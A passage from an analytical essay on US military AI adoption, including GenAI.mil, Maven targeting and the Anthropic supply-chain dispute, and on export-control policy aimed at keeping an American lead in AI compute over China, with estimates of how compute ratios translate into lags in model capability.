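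Michael's best example of GenAI.mil's usefulness came from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. An operations order for a corps, which tells tens of thousands of soldiers what to do in a campaign, can run to more than 2,000 pages and has usually taken a team six to nine months to write. Nine writers using GenAI.mil produced one in six weeks. The order was for an exercise, and Michael did not compare its quality with that of earlier orders. If it was as good, the tool saved months while using very little compute by the standards of a frontier AI company.

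At that point the platform ran only on unclassified networks. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put commercial AI on its Secret and Top Secret networks. The Washington Examiner lists the companies as SpaceX, OpenAI, Oracle, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

Anthropic was missing from that list. Its model Claude had previously been the only one allowed on the classified network. Hegseth's memorandum required every AI contract to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days, but Anthropic wanted extra safeguards on military use of its models. The talks broke down, and in early March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it had historically reserved for foreign firms. Anthropic sued. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026) reports that a judge in California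 ruled for the company, while an appeals court in Washington had yet to decide.

According to Michael, the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers by 10 September. A commercial supplier can evidently refuse the Pentagon's terms, which was rarely a worry with the laboratories that worked on stealth. But in about six months the Pentagon replaced most of what Anthropic did, because several other American companies had good enough models.

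Project Maven has grown from a tool for sorting video into one for choosing targets. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, the military used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, together with Claude. The Washington Examiner, citing the Washington Post, reports that the two systems sifted classified data from satellites and other surveillance as it arrived. They suggested hundreds of targets with precise locations, which sped up the campaign. Hegseth told senators that humans still made the decisions and that AI was "not making lethal decisions".

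The results of that war were mixed. The United States carried out over 13,000 strikes in 39 days, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). Iran still launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, damaged or destroyed at least eight American aircraft, and kept control of the Strait of Hormuz after the fighting stopped. Faster targeting may well have helped, but the article credits traditional airpower with control of the skies. Iran is also a much weaker opponent than China, so the campaign is poor evidence of what AI would do in a war over Taiwan.

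At a conference for special operations forces, Michael described the department as being in the early innings of its transformation, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Asymmetric Edge*. A critic in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* complained that the budget had not followed Hegseth's strategy, and that China could put its technology companies to work for its military much faster than the United States could. Michael made a similar point in GovCIO's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China*, saying that when China's leaders make something a national priority, "they can dictate top down". If Michael and the critic are right, the Pentagon could keep its lead in compute and still fall behind in using AI.

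### Michael's case for staying ahead

None of this has made Pentagon officials more relaxed about the technology itself. Michael told the Senate Armed Services Committee in May that American troops could die if the country failed to maintain technological dominance, according to the Department of War's *War Department's Science Enterprise Maintains Tight Focus on Half Dozen Key Areas*. In his House testimony he described his task as guaranteeing a "decisive and overwhelming advantage in any domain of warfare". He was describing the dominance that Perry had announced in 1997 and extending it to every kind of war, though officials tend to speak like this when they defend their programmes before Congress. An advantage that only offset China's larger missile force would not meet Michael's standard.

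Michael also doubts the dangers that might justify a limit. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, wrote in a widely read post that AI insiders believed the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Claims Journal reports that Michael dismissed this kind of thinking as a "doom loop". He thought the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with the government could reduce the potential harms.

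Two days after Michael spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the AI industry must slow itself down. But Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad. Michael and Amodei disagreed about how dangerous AI was, but neither proposed giving up the American lead in compute.

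## When did a lead in computing power become a policy goal?

The United States and its allies restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc for most of the Cold War, usually to keep Moscow some years behind. American officials took a similar approach to China until 2022, when the Biden administration decided that the lead in advanced chips should be as large as possible. The Trump administration has since let China buy better chips, while trying to stop Chinese companies from evading the remaining controls.

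### The Cold War embargo

Western governments ran the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), whose members were NATO countries and Japan. They kept a list of more than 500 items that their companies could not freely sell to the Soviet bloc or China. A member could ask for an exception, and Britain, which disliked many of the restrictions, used exceptions to sell computers. Leese (2023) writes in *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* that the controls forced Moscow always to "play catch-up".

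In 1970 Soviet planners ordered a 260% increase in computer production over five years, which their industry had no chance of achieving. The industry relied heavily on the Ryad series, pirated copies of IBM's System/360. The government therefore bought Western machines, which détente made easier in the 1970s, and stole what it could not buy. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer secretly working for French intelligence, revealed how deeply Soviet spies had penetrated Western technology companies.

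The United States also tried selling computers under supervision. In March 1974 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, raised the processing speed above which a computer needed a special export licence, but demanded stricter controls after the sale. Westerners based permanently in the Soviet Union inspected the machines and could scale a system down on the spot if it exceeded the agreed computing power. This is a precedent for limiting a rival's computing power and checking the limit on the rival's territory, although the limit was a condition of buying Western equipment and applied only to the buyer.

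Critics in Congress and the military thought these controls were too weak. A 1973 RAND report for the Pentagon found that the Soviet Union had narrowed the computer gap through purchases, illegal transfers and espionage. In 1976, a panel led by J. Fred Bucy persuaded the government to worry more about know-how than about machines. The panel feared that Soviet engineers would learn to design advanced computers by operating and maintaining them for years, though it didn't expect them to learn much by taking one apart. In the 1980s, President Ronald Reagan added more technology to the CoCom list, tightened enforcement and imposed further American controls.

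The embargo supported the offset strategy because the new weapons depended on computers at almost every step, from designing a stealth aircraft to picking out tanks in radar data. In 1983 Nikolai Ogarkov, the Soviet chief of staff, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that modern military power was based on technology, and technology on computers. He thought the Soviet Union could not match the quality of American arms "for a generation or two".

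It is hard to know how much of this the embargo caused. Ogarkov blamed Soviet society, which he said could not make computers widely available. The armed forces built three unconnected warning and control networks. When the computing pioneer Anatoly Kitov proposed in 1959 that the military share its computers with civilian planners, his superiors removed him from his post. Buying from the West may also have held back Soviet computing, because Moscow gave up most of its own computer designs once it could buy or copy foreign ones. Leese, a US Navy intelligence officer who wants Washington to learn from the period, concludes that embargoes have limited effects without better protection against theft.

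### Two generations ahead

Before 2022, American policy on sales to China also aimed for a moderate lead. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) describes a general practice of staying one or two generations ahead in key technologies. In 2018, for example, the first Trump administration blocked only a limited set of the newest manufacturing equipment from sale to Chinese chipmakers. It also restricted particular companies it considered security threats.

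In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) made a lead in computing power an explicit goal. Congress had created the commission to advise the government on AI, and Robert Work, who had promoted the Third Offset, helped lead it. The commissioners warned that the United States was losing its edge in microelectronics and had to act "to stay at least two generations ahead" of potential adversaries. They also wanted to revive domestic chip manufacturing.

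In chipmaking, a generation usually means an advance in the manufacturing process that lets a factory fit more transistors onto a chip. Each advance has taken roughly two or three years, so a two-generation lead would be about five years. The word can also mean a family of products, such as Nvidia's Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, or its successor, Blackwell.

Work believed that the United States already had a two-generation lead in hardware, but that the lead was precarious because so many of the chips came from Taiwan. In remarks republished by WestExec, a consulting firm, he warned that if China absorbed the island, the United States could go from two generations ahead to two behind.

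If the goal is a two-generation lead, officials can tell when the lead is big enough and then let companies sell older chips to China. As American chips improve, the best chip that China may buy improves too. The goal doesn't specify how many older chips companies may sell.

### As large a lead as possible

On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned the policy of staying only a couple of generations ahead, which he called a "sliding scale" in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He wanted the United States to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as fundamental as advanced logic and memory chips. AI needs both logic chips, which do the calculations, and memory chips, which store the data.

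Sullivan argued that computing multiplied progress in many other fields, including military modernisation. He described a competitor, evidently China, that would spend almost without limit to overtake the United States. He was encouraged by recent sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and he thought export controls could gradually weaken an adversary's forces. This was optimistic, since Russia kept fighting for years.

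Under the new goal, as under dominance, no lead would ever be large enough. An official who took it literally would have to reject any agreement that reduced the American lead, even one that left the United States far ahead. But Sullivan was talking about a lead in chip technology and didn't propose a ratio between the two countries' total compute.

Three weeks later, the Commerce Department announced broad controls on chip sales to China. *US imposes additional export controls restrictions on advanced computing* (2022), by the law firm Covington, connected the controls directly to Sullivan's speech.

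The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave its reasons for the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. Other uses included autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence, and the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The bureau also objected to Chinese surveillance of ordinary citizens, but most of its reasons were military and close to the Pentagon's reasons for wanting more compute itself.

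The bureau said it would normally refuse licences to send advanced chips to anyone in China, including civilian companies. It argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which breaks down the barriers between civilian firms and the armed forces, made it harder to tell which items were for military use. The same argument would count against a treaty that limited only military compute, because the US government has already decided that it can't reliably distinguish the Chinese army's chips from everyone else's.

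The controls set a fixed limit on the performance of chips China could buy. Phillips-Robins and Tan recount that the Biden administration then lowered the limit several times and placed more restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Even an unchanged limit would have widened the lead, because American chips kept getting faster and China could not buy any above the limit.

### Return to the sliding scale

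In its last weeks, the Biden administration tried to extend the controls to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the diffusion rule, would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips. It also covered some advanced AI models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the rule wasn't "worth replacing", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

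The administration still wanted to limit China's compute. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House treated denying advanced compute to adversaries as a matter of national security and recommended location checks on chips to catch smuggling. It also wanted American companies to sell chips and models to allies so that those countries would not come to depend on Chinese technology.

That same month, however, the administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China, which it had stopped three months earlier, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sales by calling the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. In December Trump announced that China could buy the H200 as well. Phillips-Robins and Tan cite reports that officials planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the state of the art, an approach much like the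 sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected.

The H200 is old by American standards, but it has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, then China's best chip, and 50% more memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of memory). Officials who compared the H200 with the newer Blackwell chips could say that the United States was keeping its lead, while critics compared it with the 910C and saw a large improvement for China.

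In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licences to export the H200 and similar chips to China. Exporters had to certify that the sales would not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity from them. Laboratories in the United States had to test the chips before export, and Chinese buyers had to prevent unauthorised users from using them remotely. The bureau also capped shipments of each product to China at half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

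### Better chips or more compute?

The 50% cap limited quantity, which a lead in chip generations doesn't take into account. A generation lead compares only the best chips available to each country, whereas a lead in total compute depends on how many chips each country has and how much each chip can do.

Suppose a new chip does three times as much work as an old one. The United States owns a million new chips, while China starts with 300,000 old ones and then buys 2.7 million more.

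| | Number of chips | Work per chip | Total compute | US lead in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 million new | 3 | 3 million | |
| China before the purchase | 300,000 old | 1 | 300,000 | 10 to 1 |
| China after the purchase | 3 million old | 1 | 3 million | None |

After the sale, the United States is still a generation ahead in chips, but the two countries have equal compute. In practice, the older chips would use more electricity for the same work, and linking three times as many of them for one large training run would be harder. Running a finished model is easier to divide among separate groups of chips. Most projects in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy involve running models, so a rival could do much of the same work on older hardware.

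Phillips-Robins and Tan estimated that the January rule could allow sales of as many as 2 million H200s to China. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than that. Sales of 2 million would have roughly doubled the compute inside China. If American compute had stayed the same, an American lead of 7 to 1 would have fallen to 3.5 to 1. American companies were also buying chips quickly, so the actual fall would have been smaller.

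The cap would not by itself have brought the overall ratio down to 2 to 1, because it applied to each product separately and China could not buy the newest ones. But if the administration applied the same rule to each new generation, the lead would keep shrinking. China would also add its own chips and any it could smuggle.

Phillips-Robins and Tan work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Phillips-Robins advised Biden's commerce secretary from 2023 to 2025. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that the Trump administration will sell chips to China. They suggest selling chips that match the best China can make in commercial quantities, and limiting the number so that the United States keeps about 8 or 9 times as much total compute as China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, wants a stricter rule that would allow exports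 only while American data centres have at least ten times as much AI compute as Chinese ones.

Either policy would require the government to know the ratio. Phillips-Robins and Tan put it between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 in April 2026. Epoch AI's newer count by location puts it at 7 to 1, a level at which Moolenaar's rule would already prohibit any sales. Estimates of Chinese production also differ. The Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000.

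Errors in estimating the ratio could also have lasting effects. Moolenaar proposed that the intelligence agencies estimate it once a year, so an error could let through a year's worth of chips, which would stay in use for several more years. DeepSeek, for example, probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that entered China before the United States tightened its controls in 2023.

A numerical target still has an advantage over Sullivan's goal, because it lets officials decide that a lead is large enough. Someone who wants 8 to 1 can bargain with someone who wants 3 to 1, but it is much harder to bargain with someone who wants the largest lead possible.

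### How many chips reached China?

Far fewer H200s arrived than the January rule allowed. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy them, but Nvidia had delivered none. In July Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal". Larger deliveries needed Beijing's approval as well as Washington's. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that American licences were understood to allow up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

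Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 100,000 chips, or 4 to 5% of the compute in China at the end of 2025. The policy is therefore better evidence of what the administration was willing to allow than of how much of its lead the US lost.

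### The rule on remote access

In early 2026, perhaps a third of the compute available to Chinese companies was in chips they rented abroad and used over the internet, without importing anything. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule to restrict this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's official term for AI, says that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to evade existing controls, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the text of the rule names training advanced models as the activity to prevent.

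Under the main provision, according to Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, too few to train a leading model quickly. Data centres linked to share work count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several sites.

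The rule also requires licences for most advanced chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will divert the chips. It took effect on 19 November and formally removed most of the diffusion rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports. The effect on China's compute will depend on how many licences the department grants and whether it can find out who is using the chips.

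By this point, American policy covered the quality of the chips that China could import, as well as the quantity of H200s and the total computing power that a data centre abroad could provide to Chinese customers. Officials had moved closer to managing total compute, although they hadn't adopted a ratio.

### What officials have traded for part of the lead

The administration expected chip sales to help American companies keep a larger share of the Chinese market. It also arranged for H200s to pass through the United States on the way to China so that it could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Cold War offers some support for the market share argument, since buying Western computers left the Soviet industry dependent on foreign designs, but the Soviet Union also used those purchases to narrow the gap.

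Good relations with Beijing were another aim, especially during a year of summits. The Commerce Department delayed restrictions on more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, as the administration tried to avoid raising tensions, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Trump had turned export controls into a "bargaining chip". Trump came close to agreeing with him in November, when reporters asked about a delay in restricting Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Tang (2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing and said he understood "both sides of it".

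An administration that talks constantly about AI dominance was prepared to let China roughly double its compute in exchange for money, market share and a calmer relationship. Those aims are unrelated to AI safety, but the administration's willingness to trade shows that senior officials will weigh the lead against other interests.

US officials have not accepted equality in computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security began its January rule by affirming the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and it capped H200 sales to China at half the number sold in the United States. The bureau also wrote that the rule's conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States in a way that would harm national security, wording that would permit equality if read alone.

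Selling chips is also an easier concession than a treaty. The sales did not require any American company to give up hardware, and the licensing conditions protected American customers from delays. Washington could also tighten the rules again at any time. An equal cap would restrict American companies as well as Chinese ones, and would be harder to reverse.

Congress is moving to limit the president's freedom to approve chip sales. House and Senate leaders have agreed to add three export control bills to the annual defence bill, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). H200 sales would still be allowed case by case. The ban would temporarily write a one-generation lead into law, but it would not guarantee any particular lead in total compute.

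## Does military strength depend on having more compute?

A national lead in compute helps a military only if the extra chips give it better models or let its models do more work. The American lead in models is probably less than a year, and the publicly known military uses of AI seem to need few chips. Compute could matter much more if armed forces start running very large numbers of AI agents.

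### Better models and more work

More training compute lets a company build more capable AI models. It can train a larger model on more data, and its researchers can run more experiments to find better methods. A more capable model might detect a camouflaged launcher that a less capable one misses, or flag that a plan relies on a bridge too weak for tanks.

Two countries with the same model can get very different amounts of work from it if one has much more inference compute, because every copy needs chips to run on. A country with seven times as many chips can run seven times as many agents or search seven times as much drone footage in an hour.

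Some military AI needs a large data centre, but some has to run on a small chip in the field:

| Task | Where the computing happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model | Large data centre | Thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly for weeks |
| Playing out a campaign thousands of times with AI agents | One large data centre or several smaller ones | Each run is separate, so more chips simply mean more runs |
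| Searching satellite images and video of a whole region | Mostly data centres | There is far too much material for a computer in the field |
| Drafting orders and summarising reports | A few servers | The work is mostly text |
| Recognising a target from a drone while the enemy jams its radio | A small chip on the drone | The drone has little power and can't count on a link to a data centre |

The small chips still depend indirectly on data centres, where engineers train the drone's model before loading it. But that model is much smaller than a leading chatbot, so training it takes far less compute. A cap on data-centre chips would do little to stop either country from building more or better drones.

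### How long does a lead in models last?

Better algorithms let companies reach the same capability with less compute each year, so a country with fewer chips can eventually match today's best model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) divides this into two effects. The access effect lets more countries and companies reach a given capability. The performance effect gives everyone, including the leader, more capability from the compute they already have. The leader therefore gets each new capability first, and usually has a more capable model by the time a follower catches up to the earlier one.

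A simple formula gives the length of the delay. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower and uses an amount C to train a model today. If algorithms improve by a factor g each year and the follower shares in that progress, then after t years the follower needs only C/gᵗ to train an equally good model. It has C/R. It catches up with today's model when gᵗ = R, which means:

t = ln R / ln g

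*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates g by combining 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability and comparing each model's position with the compute used to train it. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, so g is ln 6, or about 1.79. A compute ratio of 15 to 1, close to the ratio when chips are counted by owner, then gives a lead of ln 15 / g = 2.71 / 1.79, or about 18 months. At 7 to 1, the ratio when chips are counted by location, the lead is about 13 months.

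On the same scale, 15 times as much compute raises capability by about 0.45 points, somewhat less than the 0.56-point difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, both released by OpenAI in 2025. A military with that much more compute would therefore have a noticeably better model, but not a completely different kind of model.

Because the formula uses logarithms, each halving of the compute ratio shortens the leader's lead in models by the same amount, a little under five months. A drop from 14:1 to 7:1 shortens it no more than a drop from 2:1 to 1:1. A leader with a 14:1 advantage could therefore give up half of it and keep most of its lead.

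These figures are rough. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate how capability rises with compute for only three families of models, all from Meta. Their range for g is from 1, at which the follower never catches up, to 50, at which a 15-to-1 ratio means a lead of only eight months. A second method gave a central estimate of 9.

### Why China is closer than the formula suggests

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, also put the gap at eight months in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026). He thought that much tighter export controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months.

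Much of the difference arises because the formula includes yearly improvements in the follower's algorithms but no new chips. If the follower's compute also grows by a factor h each year, the lag falls to ln R / (ln g + ln h). The table uses g = 6 and, for the last column, h = 2.5, which is about the recent growth rate of world chip sales.

| Compute ratio | Lag if the follower's compute stays fixed | Lag if it grows 2.5 times a year |
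|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1 | 26 months | 17 months |
| 15 to 1 | 18 months | 12 months |
| 7 to 1 | 13 months | 9 months |
| 2 to 1 | 5 months | 3 months |
| 1 to 1 | None | None |

At 7 to 1, this gives almost exactly McGuire's eight months. McGuire's forecast for tighter controls also fits. He expected China to produce about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, a ratio of 50 to 1. That would mean a gap of 17 to 26 months if China had to rely on its own chips. Because g is so uncertain, some of this agreement must be luck, but it suggests that an eight-month gap is compatible with compute being important.

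A national ratio also exaggerates the advantage of any one American company. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute, all American, together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, fewer than the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated all Chinese users could access a few months later. A Chinese company with a tenth of that 2.8 million would have had about a sixth as much compute as OpenAI.

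Followers may also benefit from faster algorithmic progress than leaders do. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At those rates, a follower with one-fifteenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current capability in 8 to 12 months without new chips. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that a few inefficient models drive the result. Meta and xAI, the commenter argued, had used huge amounts of compute on Llama 3.1 and Grok 3 to make up for mediocre algorithms, which made later models look very efficient by comparison. This is a good reason not to use 60 as the general rate of progress, but it matters less for a follower, who can still catch up faster when the leader has used compute inefficiently.

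### Copying and downloading models

Some of the follower's progress comes from copying. Elbaum considers distillation a major reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed. He cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports that the best American model's lead on the Arena leaderboard fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. He also cites Stanford researchers who spent $600 to produce a model that followed instructions about as well as a much more expensive one, compared with the $82,000 it cost to train Meta's Llama. That comparison overstates the savings from distillation, because the researchers started with a Llama model that Meta had already paid to train.

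Copying a model requires access to it, so copiers can't easily overtake the best model or copy one that a company keeps to itself. Elbaum therefore wants the Pentagon to arrange a period of exclusive access to important new models before their public release. This could preserve a military lead of a few months without any lead in compute, but only if the companies agree and nobody steals the models.

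Anyone can also download an open-weight model, because its developer has published its trained weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best open-weight model on 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that the best public American model had reached 93 days earlier. Several earlier flagship models were between 71 and 175 days behind when they came out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual delay at about 4.4 months.

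These delays are shorter than McGuire's eight months partly because Raschka compared only public models. He pointed out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Benchmarks are also a poor guide to how well a model handles classified data or an enemy's attempts to deceive it. Still, any army with enough chips can run a model that was nearly as good as the best public models in the autumn.

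Raschka also found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further back than Kimi. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, while Moonshot, which makes Kimi, is much smaller. Nobody outside Amazon knows how much compute the company devoted to Ergo, but having a lot of chips evidently doesn't guarantee a better model.

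### Algorithms need compute too

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published new evidence that algorithms matter more than many outsiders had assumed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that were the best in the world at something when they came out, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress.

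A training run of 10²⁶ operations is well within China's means. It is a fifth the size of Grok 4's, and Huawei's data centre at Horinger could do it in about three weeks. Anthropic's strongest models could have used more, though, according to one commenter in the replies to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread about the figure.

Kaplan also gave examples of models that improved a great deal after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for solving problems, can produce such gains. Anthropic's total of 10²⁶ operations includes the compute used in this stage.

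Compute remains important because researchers need chips to find better algorithms. Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In this model, a country with equally good researchers and seven times the compute would improve its algorithms about 2.4 times as fast. The true advantage could be larger, because AI agents now do part of the labour and also run on chips.

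*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also treats algorithmic progress as partly a product of investment in compute, so in its model, slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. The formula for the lag leaves out this effect because in it, algorithms improve each year regardless of investment in compute.

The formula also fails if the follower can't use the leader's discoveries. American companies could keep their best methods secret, and some methods work well only with a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, while some improvements do little or nothing in small tests. But the same article describes DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model whose final training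 run took 2.8 million hours of chip time on a weakened Nvidia chip, or about two months' work for 2,000 of them. So far, export controls haven't kept Chinese companies from using most of what the field has learned.

### When more copies help

The advantage from inference doesn't fade as algorithms spread. If both countries run the same model equally efficiently, the one with seven times as many chips gets seven times as much work from it. Over time, this may be the more important military reason to want compute.

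However, more work doesn't always mean more military power. Suppose a model finds 1,000 targets a day but the air force can strike only 300. Finding another 6,000 might help planners choose better targets, but the air force could still strike only 300 a day. The extra work is more useful where other resources are plentiful, such as in testing weapon designs or looking for flaws in software.

Military strength also depends on how much of its compute a country gives to its armed forces. With a 7 to 1 US lead in total compute, the two countries' armed forces would have equal amounts if the United States used 1% of its compute for military work and China used 7%. China could raise its military share today without any treaty, and a cap on total compute would not prevent either country from doing so later. The national ratio is a better guide to a long war, in which both governments might take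 over much of their countries' civilian capacity.

### How much compute did recent operations need?

The Pentagon doesn't publish how many chips it uses, but reported usage figures allow a rough estimate. GenAI.mil received about 65 million prompts in its first five months. Suppose each prompt took 10,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) and each token took 200 billion operations, for a total of 1.3 × 10²³ operations. Around 100 H100 chips could have done that in five months while running at only 5% of their rated speed. Even if this estimate is ten times too low, 1,000 chips would be a tiny fraction of the millions in the United States.

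In the war with Iran, a more demanding case, the US carried out more than 13,000 strikes over 39 days. If Claude had helped with all of them and processed ten million tokens for each, about as much text as a hundred novels, fewer than 100 H100s would have been enough by the same method. Searching satellite images and video probably took more computing power, perhaps far more, and these estimates leave out secret programmes. Still, a hundred times as much work would have needed fewer than 8,000 chips.

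The campaign therefore shows that AI can speed up targeting, but gives little reason to think that the national lead in compute was decisive. American forces needed access to a good model, classified data to feed it and aircraft to act on the results. Iran could still launch thousands of drones and missiles even though American forces had all three.

Future needs may be greater than the record suggests. AI agents can work around the clock, so their compute use isn't limited by how fast a person can type questions and read answers. If each of the Pentagon's three million staff supervised ten agents, and each agent needed a tenth of an H100 on average, the Pentagon would need three million H100s, more than all the AI chips in China at the end of 2025. The Pentagon is nowhere near this, but its plans for Agent Network and Enterprise Agents would move it in that direction.

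### What the Gulf War shows about skill

The 1991 Gulf War did more than any other event to convince American officials that technology wins wars. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) asked why the coalition had lost only 240 of its 795,000 troops, or fewer than one in 3,000. That was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the 1967 Six-Day War, and even the most accurate published forecast had been too high by a factor of three.

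Neither air power nor the Army's advanced tanks explained the low losses. The usual explanation was that air power had destroyed Iraq's equipment or its will to fight before the ground war began, but about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and elite Republican Guard units fought back. The Marines mostly had tanks from the 1960s, without thermal sights or modern armour, yet they lost fewer than the Army did.

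Biddle studied one battle, 73 Easting, closely. In a sandstorm, an American troop of 9 tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other vehicles in about 40 minutes. Researchers had built a detailed computer reconstruction of the battle, which let analysts rerun it under different conditions. Biddle concluded that Iraqi mistakes had allowed the new weapons to perform almost as well as they did on a test range. If the Iraqis had made fewer mistakes, coalition losses would probably have reached or exceeded the forecasts, but the mistakes would not have made losses so low without the new weapons.

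Some critics replied that either technology or skill would have been enough alone. But if Biddle is right, the value of a technological lead depends on the opponent. A Chinese army that hid its launchers well, used decoys and moved often would give a targeting model fewer easy targets than Iraq gave the coalition's gunners. Better AI might still find some of the launchers. The Pentagon would be unwise to pay for more AI by cutting training, a trade Biddle warned against for weapons in general.

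### Industry and the slow spread of technology

AI also differs from a new tank because it can change almost everything a military does. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) compare it with electricity, which over decades changed communications, submarines, searchlights and the aiming of guns. Electricity also made factories more productive, so they could make more weapons. Factory owners gained little when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

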